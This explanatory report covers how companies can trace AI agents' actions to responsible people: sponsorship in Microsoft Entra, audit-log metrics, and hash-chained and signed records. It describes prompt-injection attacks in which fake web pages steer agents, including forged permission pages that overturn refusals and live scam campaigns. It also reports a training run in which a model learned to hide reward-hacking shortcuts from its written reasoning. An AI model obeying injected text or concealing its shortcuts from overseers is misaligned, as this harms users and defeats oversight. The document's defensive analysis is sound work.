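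| Manager | The person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy | No | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and justifies its requests for access. After a security incident, the sponsor may also have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. The warranty agent's sponsor would be the head of the warranty team, and its owner would be someone from IT, so that she doesn't have to manage passwords and IT doesn't have to judge warranty decisions.

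Microsoft corrected its account of the sponsor's powers in September 2026. The documentation had listed both enabling and disabling agents, but now lists only disabling them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of the change on a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, reproduces both versions. If the head of the warranty team switches the agent off by mistake, she has to ask an owner or administrator to restore it. This is sensible in an emergency, because stopping an agent is usually more urgent than restarting it. But owners are optional, so some sponsors will have only the central administrators to ask.

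Entra normally records a sponsor when an agent identity is created. If an employee creates the identity through an application and names no sponsor, that employee automatically becomes the sponsor. Administrators with special roles for managing agents are exempt, so they don't accumulate responsibility for everything they set up. An employee could become a sponsor without choosing the role, so Entra's default doesn't prove that an agent has an informed owner. Dante has a harder job with unregistered agents, because it has to infer the owner from whatever evidence they left.

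*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists new policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors and periodic reconfirmation. These policies were still in preview, meaning Microsoft had released them for trial. The log also records that in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving agents made with its Copilot Studio tool to Entra Agent ID if they lacked such an identity, so some agents built with Microsoft's own tools had been running without one.

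### Shared agents, agents made by agents, and departed owners

The oven maker's warranty team has six members, who all give instructions to the same agent in a group chat. Naming one member as owner makes it clear whom to call, but that person will sometimes be on holiday. Microsoft allows a group to be the sponsor, and every member then has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that new group sponsors must be Microsoft 365 groups or groups with dynamic membership. In a dynamic group, the system adds and removes people according to details such as their department, so the group stays up to date when somebody leaves the team. However, each of the six may assume that another is checking the agent. The company could make the group the sponsor and also name one member to carry out the reviews.

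Naming an agent's owner, whether a group or one person, doesn't show who asked for a particular action. If one of the six tells the agent to refund a customer, the company needs to record that person's name with the refund, in addition to recording who owns the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording both the agent's identity and the person or system that started each action.

When one agent creates another, there may be no human creator to ask. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal. The simplest way to do this is to give the new agent the same owner as the agent that created it. If Maya's research agent starts a helper to look for complaints, Maya owns the helper too, and the company can trace any helper back to her through the chain of agents that created it.

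Maya shouldn't have to confirm each helper, since a single task might start dozens that last a few seconds. But Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can have their own credentials and memories. A reasonable rule would be to list a helper separately, and ask Maya about it, once it has its own credential or outlives the task. If agents with different owners share a helper, it can't simply inherit its owner, so somebody has to choose one.

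In Entra, a program that creates an agent identity with no user present must name at least one person or supported group as the sponsor. This prevents a blank entry, but a programmer could hard-code the same manager's name for every new agent. The registry would then look complete, but the manager would not know what most of the agents did.

Microsoft's documentation is least clear about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft's deployment guidance says that sponsorship automatically passes to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager won't know about the new responsibility unless the company sets up notifications. Meanwhile, the agent keeps its permissions. However, Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* lists "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator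 can add to the process for people who leave or move. If the transfer always happens automatically, it is unclear why anyone would need to add it. A company could check whether it is automatic by making a test employee a sponsor and then removing the employee's account.

Microsoft also offers tasks that email the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Even after the email, a manager who inherits thirty agents from a programmer may not know what any of them do. The handover works better if the programmer explains the agents before leaving.

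Another Entra policy, also in preview, notifies owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove many forgotten agents, but one that still sends a nightly report nobody reads would count as active and keep its access. After the survey that found so many unknown agents, Hillary Baron, a research executive at the Cloud Security Alliance, said that organisations still had gaps in how they retire agents.

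When an employee leaves, their agent may stop or keep running, depending on how it logs in. If it used the employee's account, closing that account may stop it at once, along with any work colleagues relied on. If it used an API key from another service, it may keep running. Dina's report doesn't cover what Dante does when an owner leaves, which is a serious omission because the product is meant to keep a person responsible for every agent.

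### How many companies can trace their agents

Companies that sell identity software often cite a survey to show how rare such tracing is. Strata Identity, one of these companies, reports that only 28% of organisations "can reliably trace agent actions back to a human sponsor across all environments". The Cloud Security Alliance, which conducted the survey, described the result more broadly on 5 February 2026, announcing that 28% could trace the actions "to a human or system". *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* also reports that the figure covers tracing actions to the system or human that initiated them.

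The difference matters for a product like Dante's. Suppose the oven maker can trace an export to the scheduling program that starts an agent every night, but doesn't know who set up the schedule. The company could count towards the 28% under the original wording, even though it hasn't found a human sponsor. The share that can always trace an agent's actions to a person may therefore be lower than 28%.

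The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. Strata paid for it and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts handled the results. Strata benefits if companies believe they have a problem, which is a reason for caution about how the questions framed it. The answers are also the respondents' own estimates, because the survey did not time how long they took to trace an agent's unexplained action to the person behind it.

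The other 72% may include companies that can trace their agents almost everywhere, since a gap on one old server would be enough to rule out "all environments". Some respondents may also have had few agents to trace. According to the web page for the Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 40% of organisations have agents in production, 31% are running pilots or tests, and 19% plan to deploy them within a year.

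The same page reports that 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% had records that were not real-time. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. These answers were more than a year old by Dante's launch, so some of the planned registries may now exist.

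## How can an agent's actions be reconstructed afterwards?

Once the oven maker has Maya's name in its registry, it knows whom to call about the exported customer records. But Maya never saw the export, so she can't explain it. The company needs a trace, an ordered record of the agent's instructions, tool calls, results and approvals. Dante says its software traces what someone told an agent, what the agent did, and which systems and data it touched. That description leaves out who approved an action and whether anyone could alter the record later.

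*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a trace needs before anyone can rely on it. The paper defines accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened. The investigator who opens the logs a week after Maya's export is auditing, but her chances of reconstructing what happened depend on how auditable the company made the system when it chose what to log.

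The paper's central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is a little too strong for everyday use, since a colleague might remember approving the export. But a company can't rely on someone remembering, and agents do many things that no person watches.

An audit should end in a five-part verdict, and Nian and colleagues set one condition for each part. The table applies these conditions to Maya's case.

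| Condition | Question for the investigator | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The export, with enough detail to reconstruct its effect |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Refusals, retries, approvals and handovers between agents |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every detail that the company's rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the export back to Maya's request |
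| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Each condition can fail even when the other four are met. For example, a log might record every action in full and still be useless because the person under investigation could edit it.

### Scoring the record of Maya's request

Suppose the oven maker's agent software requires approval for any export of more than 500 customer records. Maya's research agent and its helper take ten actions that matter to an audit. Such actions include tool calls, file operations, approvals and handovers, but not the model's internal calculations. The investigator needs five fields to reconstruct each action. These are usually the time, the agent, the tool, the request details and the result. For an approval, they are the time, the requesting agent, the request, the decision and the approver.

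| Step | Action | Fields kept | Missing from the record | Full chain to the people responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research agent opens the supplier's website | 4 of 5 | Text of the page | Yes |
| 2 | Research agent searches the purchasing files | 4 of 5 | Search results | Yes |
| 3 | Research agent opens the supplier's order history | 5 of 5 | Nothing | Yes |
| 4 | Research agent starts the helper | No entry | Everything | No |
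| 5 | Helper searches the customer database for complaints | 3 of 5 | Search terms and results | No |
| 6 | Helper tries to export the customer table, and the software refuses | No entry | Everything | No |
| 7 | Somebody approves the export | 4 of 5 | Approver | No |
| 8 | Helper exports the customer table | 3 of 5 | Details of the request and the result | No |
| 9 | Helper saves the records to a file | 3 of 5 | File's location and the result | No |
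| 10 | Research agent sends Maya her page | 4 of 5 | Text of the page | Yes |

Three of the paper's metrics follow from the table:

```
action coverage          = recorded actions / relevant actions           =  8 / 10 = 0.8
record fidelity          = surviving fields / fields needed              = 30 / 40 = 0.75
attribution completeness = actions with a full chain / relevant actions  =  4 / 10 = 0.4
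```

Fidelity covers only the eight recorded actions, which need five fields each, or 40 in total. The metric is the average share of required fields recorded per action, but dividing all the recorded fields by 40 gives the same answer here because every action needs the same number. Coverage and fidelity detect different faults, so a log containing only "tool called" for each of ten actions would score 1.0 for coverage and almost nothing for fidelity.

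The numbers don't measure how much each gap matters. The text of the supplier's page is one missing field out of ten, but without it the investigator can't tell an attack from the agent's own mistake.

Attribution is the weakest score, mostly because of step 4. The software didn't log the start of the helper, so the investigator can see that a helper exported the records but not which agent it was working for. If the software had logged step 4 and named the helper in the entry, she could have traced steps 4, 5, 8 and 9 back to Maya. Attribution completeness would have risen from 0.4 to 0.8, and action coverage only from 0.8 to 0.9. A company with a limited budget for logging should probably start with handovers.

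Lifecycle coverage is the share of a task's phases, rather than its single actions, that appear in the record. Maya's request has seven phases: the research, the handover, the helper's search, the refused export, the approval, the successful export and the report. Five of them are on record, so the coverage is 5/7, or about 0.71. Nian and colleagues also measure gap burden, the length of the missing phases, which is two steps here. Both measures are useful because a run with nine of its ten phases on record might be missing one step or a thousand.

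The approval at step 7 seems routine unless the investigator knows that the export had already been refused. If she knew that the helper had tried again after a refusal, she would want to know whether it had described the export differently the second time. According to the paper, agent tools rarely record retries and refusals as separate phases. A gap in the log is also ambiguous, since it could mean that no refusal occurred or that the software didn't record one. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper treats it as an open problem.

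To call a system auditable, a company has to set a minimum for each condition, and the system must meet them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what these minimums should be. Coverage of 0.8 might be enough for an agent that summarises news but alarmingly low for one that pays suppliers.

The scores are also hard to calculate in practice, because the investigator can count eight entries in the log but can't tell from it that there should have been ten. To measure coverage, the company would have to run the agent in a test environment where separate software records everything it does, then compare the two records. It would be sensible to ask Dante or any of its competitors for this test.

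### The missing approver

Suppose the company's rule says that a manager other than the agent's user must approve any export of more than 500 records. The entry for step 7 looks like this:

```
14:06:51  asked by: helper  request: export customers, 4,200 rows  decision: approved
```

The export followed the rule if the head of customer service approved it, but broke the rule if the approval came from Maya's own account, perhaps because the agent clicked the button while logged in as her. The entry is consistent with both, so the investigator can't determine whether the rule was broken. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible outcome of a check, alongside "comply" and "violate".

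They also prove that if a rule requires a certain field, and none of the steps that could supply the field has it on record, nobody can tell from that record whether the rule was followed. The proof is short because a check that needs the approver's name can't run without it. This is easy to overlook when a vendor advertises how many events its product captures. The oven maker could log a million approvals in this format and be unable to check any of them if the required field were missing.

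The company should therefore start with its rules and use them to decide which fields to record. Suppose it has three more rules: agents may open only websites on an approved list, only registered agents may search the purchasing files, and exported customer data must stay on company drives. The investigator can check the first two, because the record includes the website's address and the name of the agent that searched the files. She can't check the third, because the record doesn't include where the exported file was saved. Two of the company's four rules are therefore decidable, a rate of 0.5.

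The rules in force at the time also have to be on record. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for agent systems that lets an auditor determine, for every recorded action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the outcome was and how the system responded. If the oven maker raised its limit from 500 records to 5,000 the day after the export, an investigator who looked up the current rule would wrongly conclude that the export hadn't needed approval.

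All of this works only for rules that a computer can check mechanically. "A manager must approve large exports" is such a rule, but "the agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer" isn't, because somebody has to judge what would identify a customer. Somebody would also have to judge whether research on a thermostat supplier justified exporting the customer table. Even checkable rules can be badly written. Besanson warns that if the rules miss a class of harmful actions, the system will be "auditable against the wrong specification".

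### Protecting the record from later changes

Someone might be tempted to edit the approval entry. Changing 4,200 rows to 420 would put the export below the limit, so it would seem to have needed no approval. Nian and colleagues grade records on four levels by how well they resist such edits.

| Level | Protection | What happens if somebody changes 4,200 to 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can edit the entries | The change leaves no sign |
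| 1: append-only | The system accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion or reordering | Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal an edit by someone who got around the system |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | The fingerprints stop matching from that point on |
| 3: signed | The system also adds a digital signature to entries or batches of entries | The signature fails, and an outsider can confirm this |

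The fingerprint at level 2 is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from its contents together with the previous entry's hash. With the hashes shortened to four characters, two neighbouring entries might look like this:

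```
step 7  approve export, 4,200 rows  previous: 5b7e  own: a93f
step 8  export customers            previous: a93f  own: 01cd
```

After the edit, the text of step 7 would no longer produce the hash a93f, which step 8 still contains. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash from step 7 onwards, so a careful company would regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the intruder can't reach.

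Signatures make this kind of forgery harder. The logging software signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them without trusting the company that kept the log. This could matter if the oven maker accused Maya of stealing the records, because her lawyer would have good reason to doubt a log that the company could have edited.

A signature doesn't make an entry true, though. If the software recorded the wrong agent's name, it would sign the mistake. And if the security team signed the log a week after the export, the signature would reveal later changes but not any made during that week. The company therefore has to protect the record from the moment the software writes it. Among the approaches to agent safety and auditing that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two offered records that reveal tampering.

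### Evidence from before, during and after a run

A company can look for gaps in its records before it starts using an agent, create better records while the agent runs, or try to recover missing information later. Nian and colleagues argue that it needs all three, because inspecting an agent's code can't show what the agent will do, and an investigator can't restore a field that nobody saved. All their evidence on the three approaches comes from tools they built themselves.

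For the first, they used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 critical. About 64% involved tools that don't check what the language model sends them. The reasoning is that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool can probably interfere with the logs too.

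This is indirect evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because the scan didn't measure the quality of anyone's records. The 617 findings may also include many false alarms, since the program put only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers used a later version of the program to scan OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probably false. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. Some of the six are research software, such as a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning experiments, and may be weak evidence about the products a company would buy.

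The second body of evidence is the most relevant to Dante. Aegis is a checking layer between an agent's model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis searches the request for signs of danger, compares it with the company's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the request, output, time and decision, which corresponds to level 3.

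Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so Maya wouldn't notice the delay. The ten actions in her case would take less than a tenth of a second longer in total, not counting the time a manager took to approve the export.

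These results are good evidence that keeping good records would not slow agents down too much, but weaker evidence about security. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a layer that misses about 6% of attacks could still have caught them all, and real attackers would adapt to it. At the same false alarm rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms daily.

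Aegis did worst on responsibility. It reliably recorded which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call. In Maya's case, it would have recorded that the helper exported 4,200 customer records, along with the time and the decision. It might not have connected the helper to the research agent, or the research agent to Maya, because the layer processes a tool call when it arrives, and the call doesn't necessarily include a record of what led to it.

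The chain therefore has to be passed along with the work. The delegated tokens of RFC 8693 are one way to do this. Besanson proposes trace trees, which adapt a method engineers use to follow a request through many computers. In a typical trace, each entry contains a reference to the entry that caused it. An investigator could follow these references from the export back to the helper's task, the research agent's plan and finally Maya's sentence. Besanson tested the wider design on a simulated purchasing task, so it is unknown how well the trees would work among agents from several vendors. If one vendor's software dropped the reference, an investigator could not follow the chain past that point.

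The third body of evidence covers cases where logs are missing. Suppose several agents write a report together, and somebody pastes it into an email without any record of which agent wrote what. Implicit execution tracing slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the key can later look for these patterns and work out which agent wrote each passage.

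In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, correct attribution fell to between 21% and 24%. Other methods reached 4% at best, but a company could hardly discipline anyone based on a method that is wrong about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also haven't tested the method against someone who deliberately tries to remove the patterns.

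The method would be of limited use to Maya's employer even if it worked perfectly. It might show that the helper wrote the paragraph about complaints in her one-page summary. But exporting a table produces no prose to analyse, and the method can't recover the approver's name. The company would also have to set it up before the agents wrote anything, probably with the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

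Nian and colleagues haven't yet combined the three approaches in a complete audit of one working system, and they studied no commercial products. Their paper is therefore more useful as a list of what to demand from a product like Dante's than as evidence of how such products perform.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The investigator could ask the agent why it exported the records, and its model would write a plausible answer, perhaps that customers' complaints were relevant to the supplier's reliability. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can store that text. This is often useful because the text may reveal a misunderstanding that the tool calls alone would not. But the model produces both kinds of explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they are complete.

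Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Developers often train models by scoring their work, and a model may learn to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

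According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

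In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

One small run can't establish how often workplace agents leave things out, and a model whose developer avoided this mistake may omit less. But the model in Google's run failed to mention about one shortcut in nine even at the start, and a company that buys an agent usually can't find out how the developer trained its model. The developer may not know everything about the model either. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody had measured this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

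Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because it could compare the model's solutions with its reasoning. An investigator likewise needs a record of the agent's tool calls made by software outside the agent. If the agent's reasoning mentions only complaints about thermostats but the checking layer recorded an export of the whole customer table, she should believe the record and treat the reasoning as a clue to what went wrong.

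The agent also shouldn't be able to write to that record. In the scan of OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to change a memory file that influences its behavior in later sessions. Someone who tampered with such an add-on could plant false information in that file. If the agent later consulted its memory to explain last week's export, it might repeat the false information, complete with dates and reasons.

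### The privacy of employees' instructions

A trace good enough for an audit is also an intimate record of someone's working life. A trace of Maya's instructions shows what she wanted to know and how she put it, which the customer database's log of the records her account opened does not. It would also include anything else she asked the agent on the morning she asked about thermostats, such as help requesting time off for medical treatment or softening an angry message to her manager.

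Other people's information ends up in the log too. If the software stores the full result of every tool call, the entry for the export contains 4,200 customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and the company has a second copy of the data it was trying to protect. Storing the name of the table, the number of rows, the columns and the destination would usually be enough.

Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. They answer the objection that auditing is too invasive by proposing to record selectively, remove sensitive details and encrypt what remains. Working back from the company's rules also helps limit what is kept. If no rule depends on the wording of Maya's request for time off, there is little reason to keep it for long.

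The company can reduce the harm from the records it keeps by limiting who can read them. It could store the text of instructions separately from the list of actions. An analyst who received an alert about the export would immediately see the agent, the tool, the number of rows and the approver. To read what Maya had typed, the analyst would have to give a reason and get a second person's consent, and would see only the instructions for that task. The system would record that the analyst had read them. Maya's manager would have no routine access, because otherwise the security log would become a way to monitor staff. Employees who feared monitoring might well go back to private accounts and unregistered agents, which leave the company with no record.

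Dina's report doesn't make clear whether the security team, which can see every agent in Dante's product, can also read the full text of everyone's instructions. A company should ask before it switches the software on, and should tell its employees the answer.

Retention rules limit how long the information can do harm. The oven maker might delete the text of instructions after 60 days but keep the actions, approvals and responsibility chains for a year, with an exception for anything under investigation. If the export was discovered after three months, the investigator would still know which agent made it, who approved it and that the agent was working for Maya. But she could no longer compare the export with Maya's instructions, which is the best evidence that Maya didn't ask for it.

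Deletion can also conflict with the protection against tampering, because removing an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the text outside the chain and put only its hash inside. The chain then stays intact after the company deletes the text, and if Maya has kept her own copy of the instruction, she can show that its hash matches the one in the chain. However, someone could guess a short instruction, such as "book sick leave for Friday", hash it and see whether it matches. Adding a random secret to each text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company deletes the secret along with the text. The company also has to give Maya a copy of the secret so that she can still show that her instruction matches.

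Nian and colleagues mention such methods but don't establish which ones leave a record detailed enough for an audit. A company could test this for its own rules by taking an old trace, deleting everything its retention policy would delete, and checking for which rules an investigator could still tell whether the agent complied.

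## What does the fake web page test show?

Dante tested AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI before its launch. It says faked web pages could steer the agents into tasks they would normally refuse, because the agents treated the pages as real permission. According to Dina, Dante also says its platform then reconstructed the agents' actions, linked them to a responsible person and identified whom the company should contact.

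Dante claims that a fake web page misled other companies' agents and that its own product traced the result. There is plenty of outside evidence that web pages can mislead agents, but only Dante's own account supports the claim about its product.

### Instructions and web pages in one stream

When Maya's agent opens the thermostat supplier's website, the software gives the model the page's text, her employer's rules and her request as one stream of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the employer and the user priority over anything in a page. But the model has only learned to do this, and it sometimes fails.

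Indirect prompt injection exploits such failures. Someone puts text in a page, file or message, and an agent reading that content obeys the text as an instruction. Unlike a direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, this attack doesn't require an account at Maya's company, and Maya may never see the text.

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring everything it reads. If the supplier's website has a notice that its safety certificates have moved to another address, the agent should go there. It has to judge which guidance serves Maya's request, and a skilled attacker will make hostile guidance look useful. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script is a possible source of hostile instructions, so even an honest supplier's page might contain some.

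In their September 2026 survey, Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a failure of authorization. They call it a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on text from a source that has none. On this reading, companies need the survey's proposed check on where information came from, as well as models that are harder to fool, because a web page can't grant permission to export customer records, however convincing it looks.

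This reading is persuasive, but the check is hard to build. Once the agent has read the supplier's page, the text could influence everything the model does next. Blocking every later action would stop the agent from finishing Maya's summary, and software that tried to trace each action to the sentence that caused it could make mistakes. The survey lists enforcement while an agent is running among the main unresolved gaps.

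### What Dante's agents may have done

Dina's description fits at least two experiments. In one, an employee gives an agent an innocent task, and a web page contains instructions for the agent to do something else. This is the usual form of indirect prompt injection, and Maya's export may be an example.

In the other case, the employee herself asks for something forbidden. Suppose someone at the oven maker asks an agent for the whole department's salaries, and the agent refuses. She then directs it to a page that looks like a notice from the personnel department approving the request, and the agent complies. The page supplies only the permission. Dante's phrase about "real permission" fits this case at least as well.

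The difference matters for Dante's product because a good trace would show that the employee was not at fault in the first experiment but was in the second. It also matters when comparing this test with others, because a model that reliably ignores strangers' instructions could still accept a forged approval for something its own user wants.

Dina gives no model versions, tasks, number of trials or success rates, and Chaturvedi's report on the company doesn't mention the test. Dante may have a fuller write-up that it can show to customers, who should ask for the following details:

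| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model versions | An old or small model may fall for a page that the developer's newest model would reject |
| Agent software and safeguards | The same model can resist attacks in one setting and fail in another |
| Tasks | Revealing a colleague's office number is much less serious than exporting a customer database |
| Refusals without the faked page | If the agents sometimes did the tasks anyway, the page explains only part of the result |
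| Trials and success rates | "Could be steered" is true whether the pages worked once in 500 tries or every time |
| Results for each developer | One weak agent and three strong ones would call for a different response from four weak ones |

Readers can easily overlook the trials in which the agent refused. Suppose an agent did a forbidden task in 30 of 100 trials without the fake page and in 40 of 100 with it. Dante could truthfully report that the agent did the task after reading a fake page, but the page would account for only about ten of those 40 cases.

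### Published measurements of resistance

Developers increasingly publish results from their own injection tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The Claude figures below come from VentureBeat's and The Decoder's reports on Anthropic's system cards. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. All the figures date from 2026.

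| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Working through a graphical screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
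| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | The same benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | Cross |

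The results for Opus 4.6 show why the missing details in Dante's test matter. Attackers always failed against the model in the restricted coding environment, but they eventually succeeded more than three-quarters of the time when it worked through a graphical screen. A company could use the same model to report that injection is either solved or a severe problem, depending on where it ran the test.

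The number of attempts matters too, though less simply than one might expect. If every attempt on the graphical screen had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to bring the total to about 79%:

```
1 - (1 - 0.178)^8 = 0.79
```

In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, probably because some attacks worked quickly while others kept failing no matter how often the testers tried. An average can therefore hide a few tasks on which an agent is very easy to mislead, and an attacker who found one of them would have no reason to try the others.

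Newer models resist injection better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate of successful attacks fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out about two months later. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes injection resistance as the area where the model's safety in agent tasks improved most. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Dante used models from early 2026, its result may have been out of date by the launch.

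Opus 5 had no failures in the browser, which is impressive, but the test could have missed a small failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Aegis's perfect score against 48 attacks has the same limitation. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder.

Indirect attacks still work much better than direct ones. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so the indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. This is a problem for workplace agents because they spend much of their time reading emails, files and pages that other people wrote.

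As TechRepublic explains, OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments. None of these rates is the chance that a company will suffer a breach, which also depends on how often its agents encounter an attack. Suppose the oven maker's agents open 50,000 pages a month and one in 10,000 is hostile. They would see five hostile pages a month, and at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% they would obey one about every seven months. But a criminal who wanted the oven maker's customer list could put many more hostile pages in front of its agents.

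Comparing developers is harder still. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta used different tests and published different kinds of safety documents. Meta had no system card for a closed model, and VentureBeat's comparison didn't cover xAI. So the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, is closer to Dante's subject because it uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark had succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Because PromptArmor set out to find attacks that work, the benchmark is better evidence that an attack is possible than that one is common. It still supports Dante's general claim with models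 current in November 2026.

The developers hardly dispute that claim. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with British and American government testers, helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic's November system card for the two models again has a section on injection in agents. The new information from Dante's test would be how often a forged permission overturns a refusal, but Dina's report doesn't include that number.

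### Fake pages on the live web

Criminals already use such pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the public web. In one, an attacker used a fake documentation page for programmers to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the money went to the attacker. In the other, a site impersonating DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, included instructions for agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

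Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 language models in an isolated environment. Four of the 26 made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. That 15% is a share of models, not of attacks, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model made this mistake.

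Among the independent tests, Zscaler's results are the closest match to Dante's. They also involve fake pages, and between them the two campaigns fooled models from three of the four developers whose models Dante tested. But the tasks in Zscaler's results were milder. A programming agent might reasonably buy a cheap licence if its user had allowed it to spend money, whereas Dante says its agents did things they would normally refuse. If that happened often with current models, it would be a more serious finding than Zscaler's.

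Indirect injections can also reach an agent through sources other than web pages. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract a company's data without any action by the user. Restricting agents to approved websites would help against Zscaler's two campaigns but not against a hostile email.

### Did the platform find the right person?

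Naming the right person in an experiment may be very easy. Dante presumably chose the agents, set up their accounts and knew who was running each one. If each agent had one registered owner and its own login, the platform could have found the contact by looking up the agent's name in a list. That lookup would fail for the warranty agent whose builder has left the oven maker, or for a service account that six people share.

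For a convincing test, someone outside Dante could set up 50 agents in a working company, some of them unregistered, and keep a private record of who started each one and why. Faked pages would mislead some of the agents while the others did ordinary work. Dante's staff would then have to identify the misled agents and the people who started them without seeing the record.

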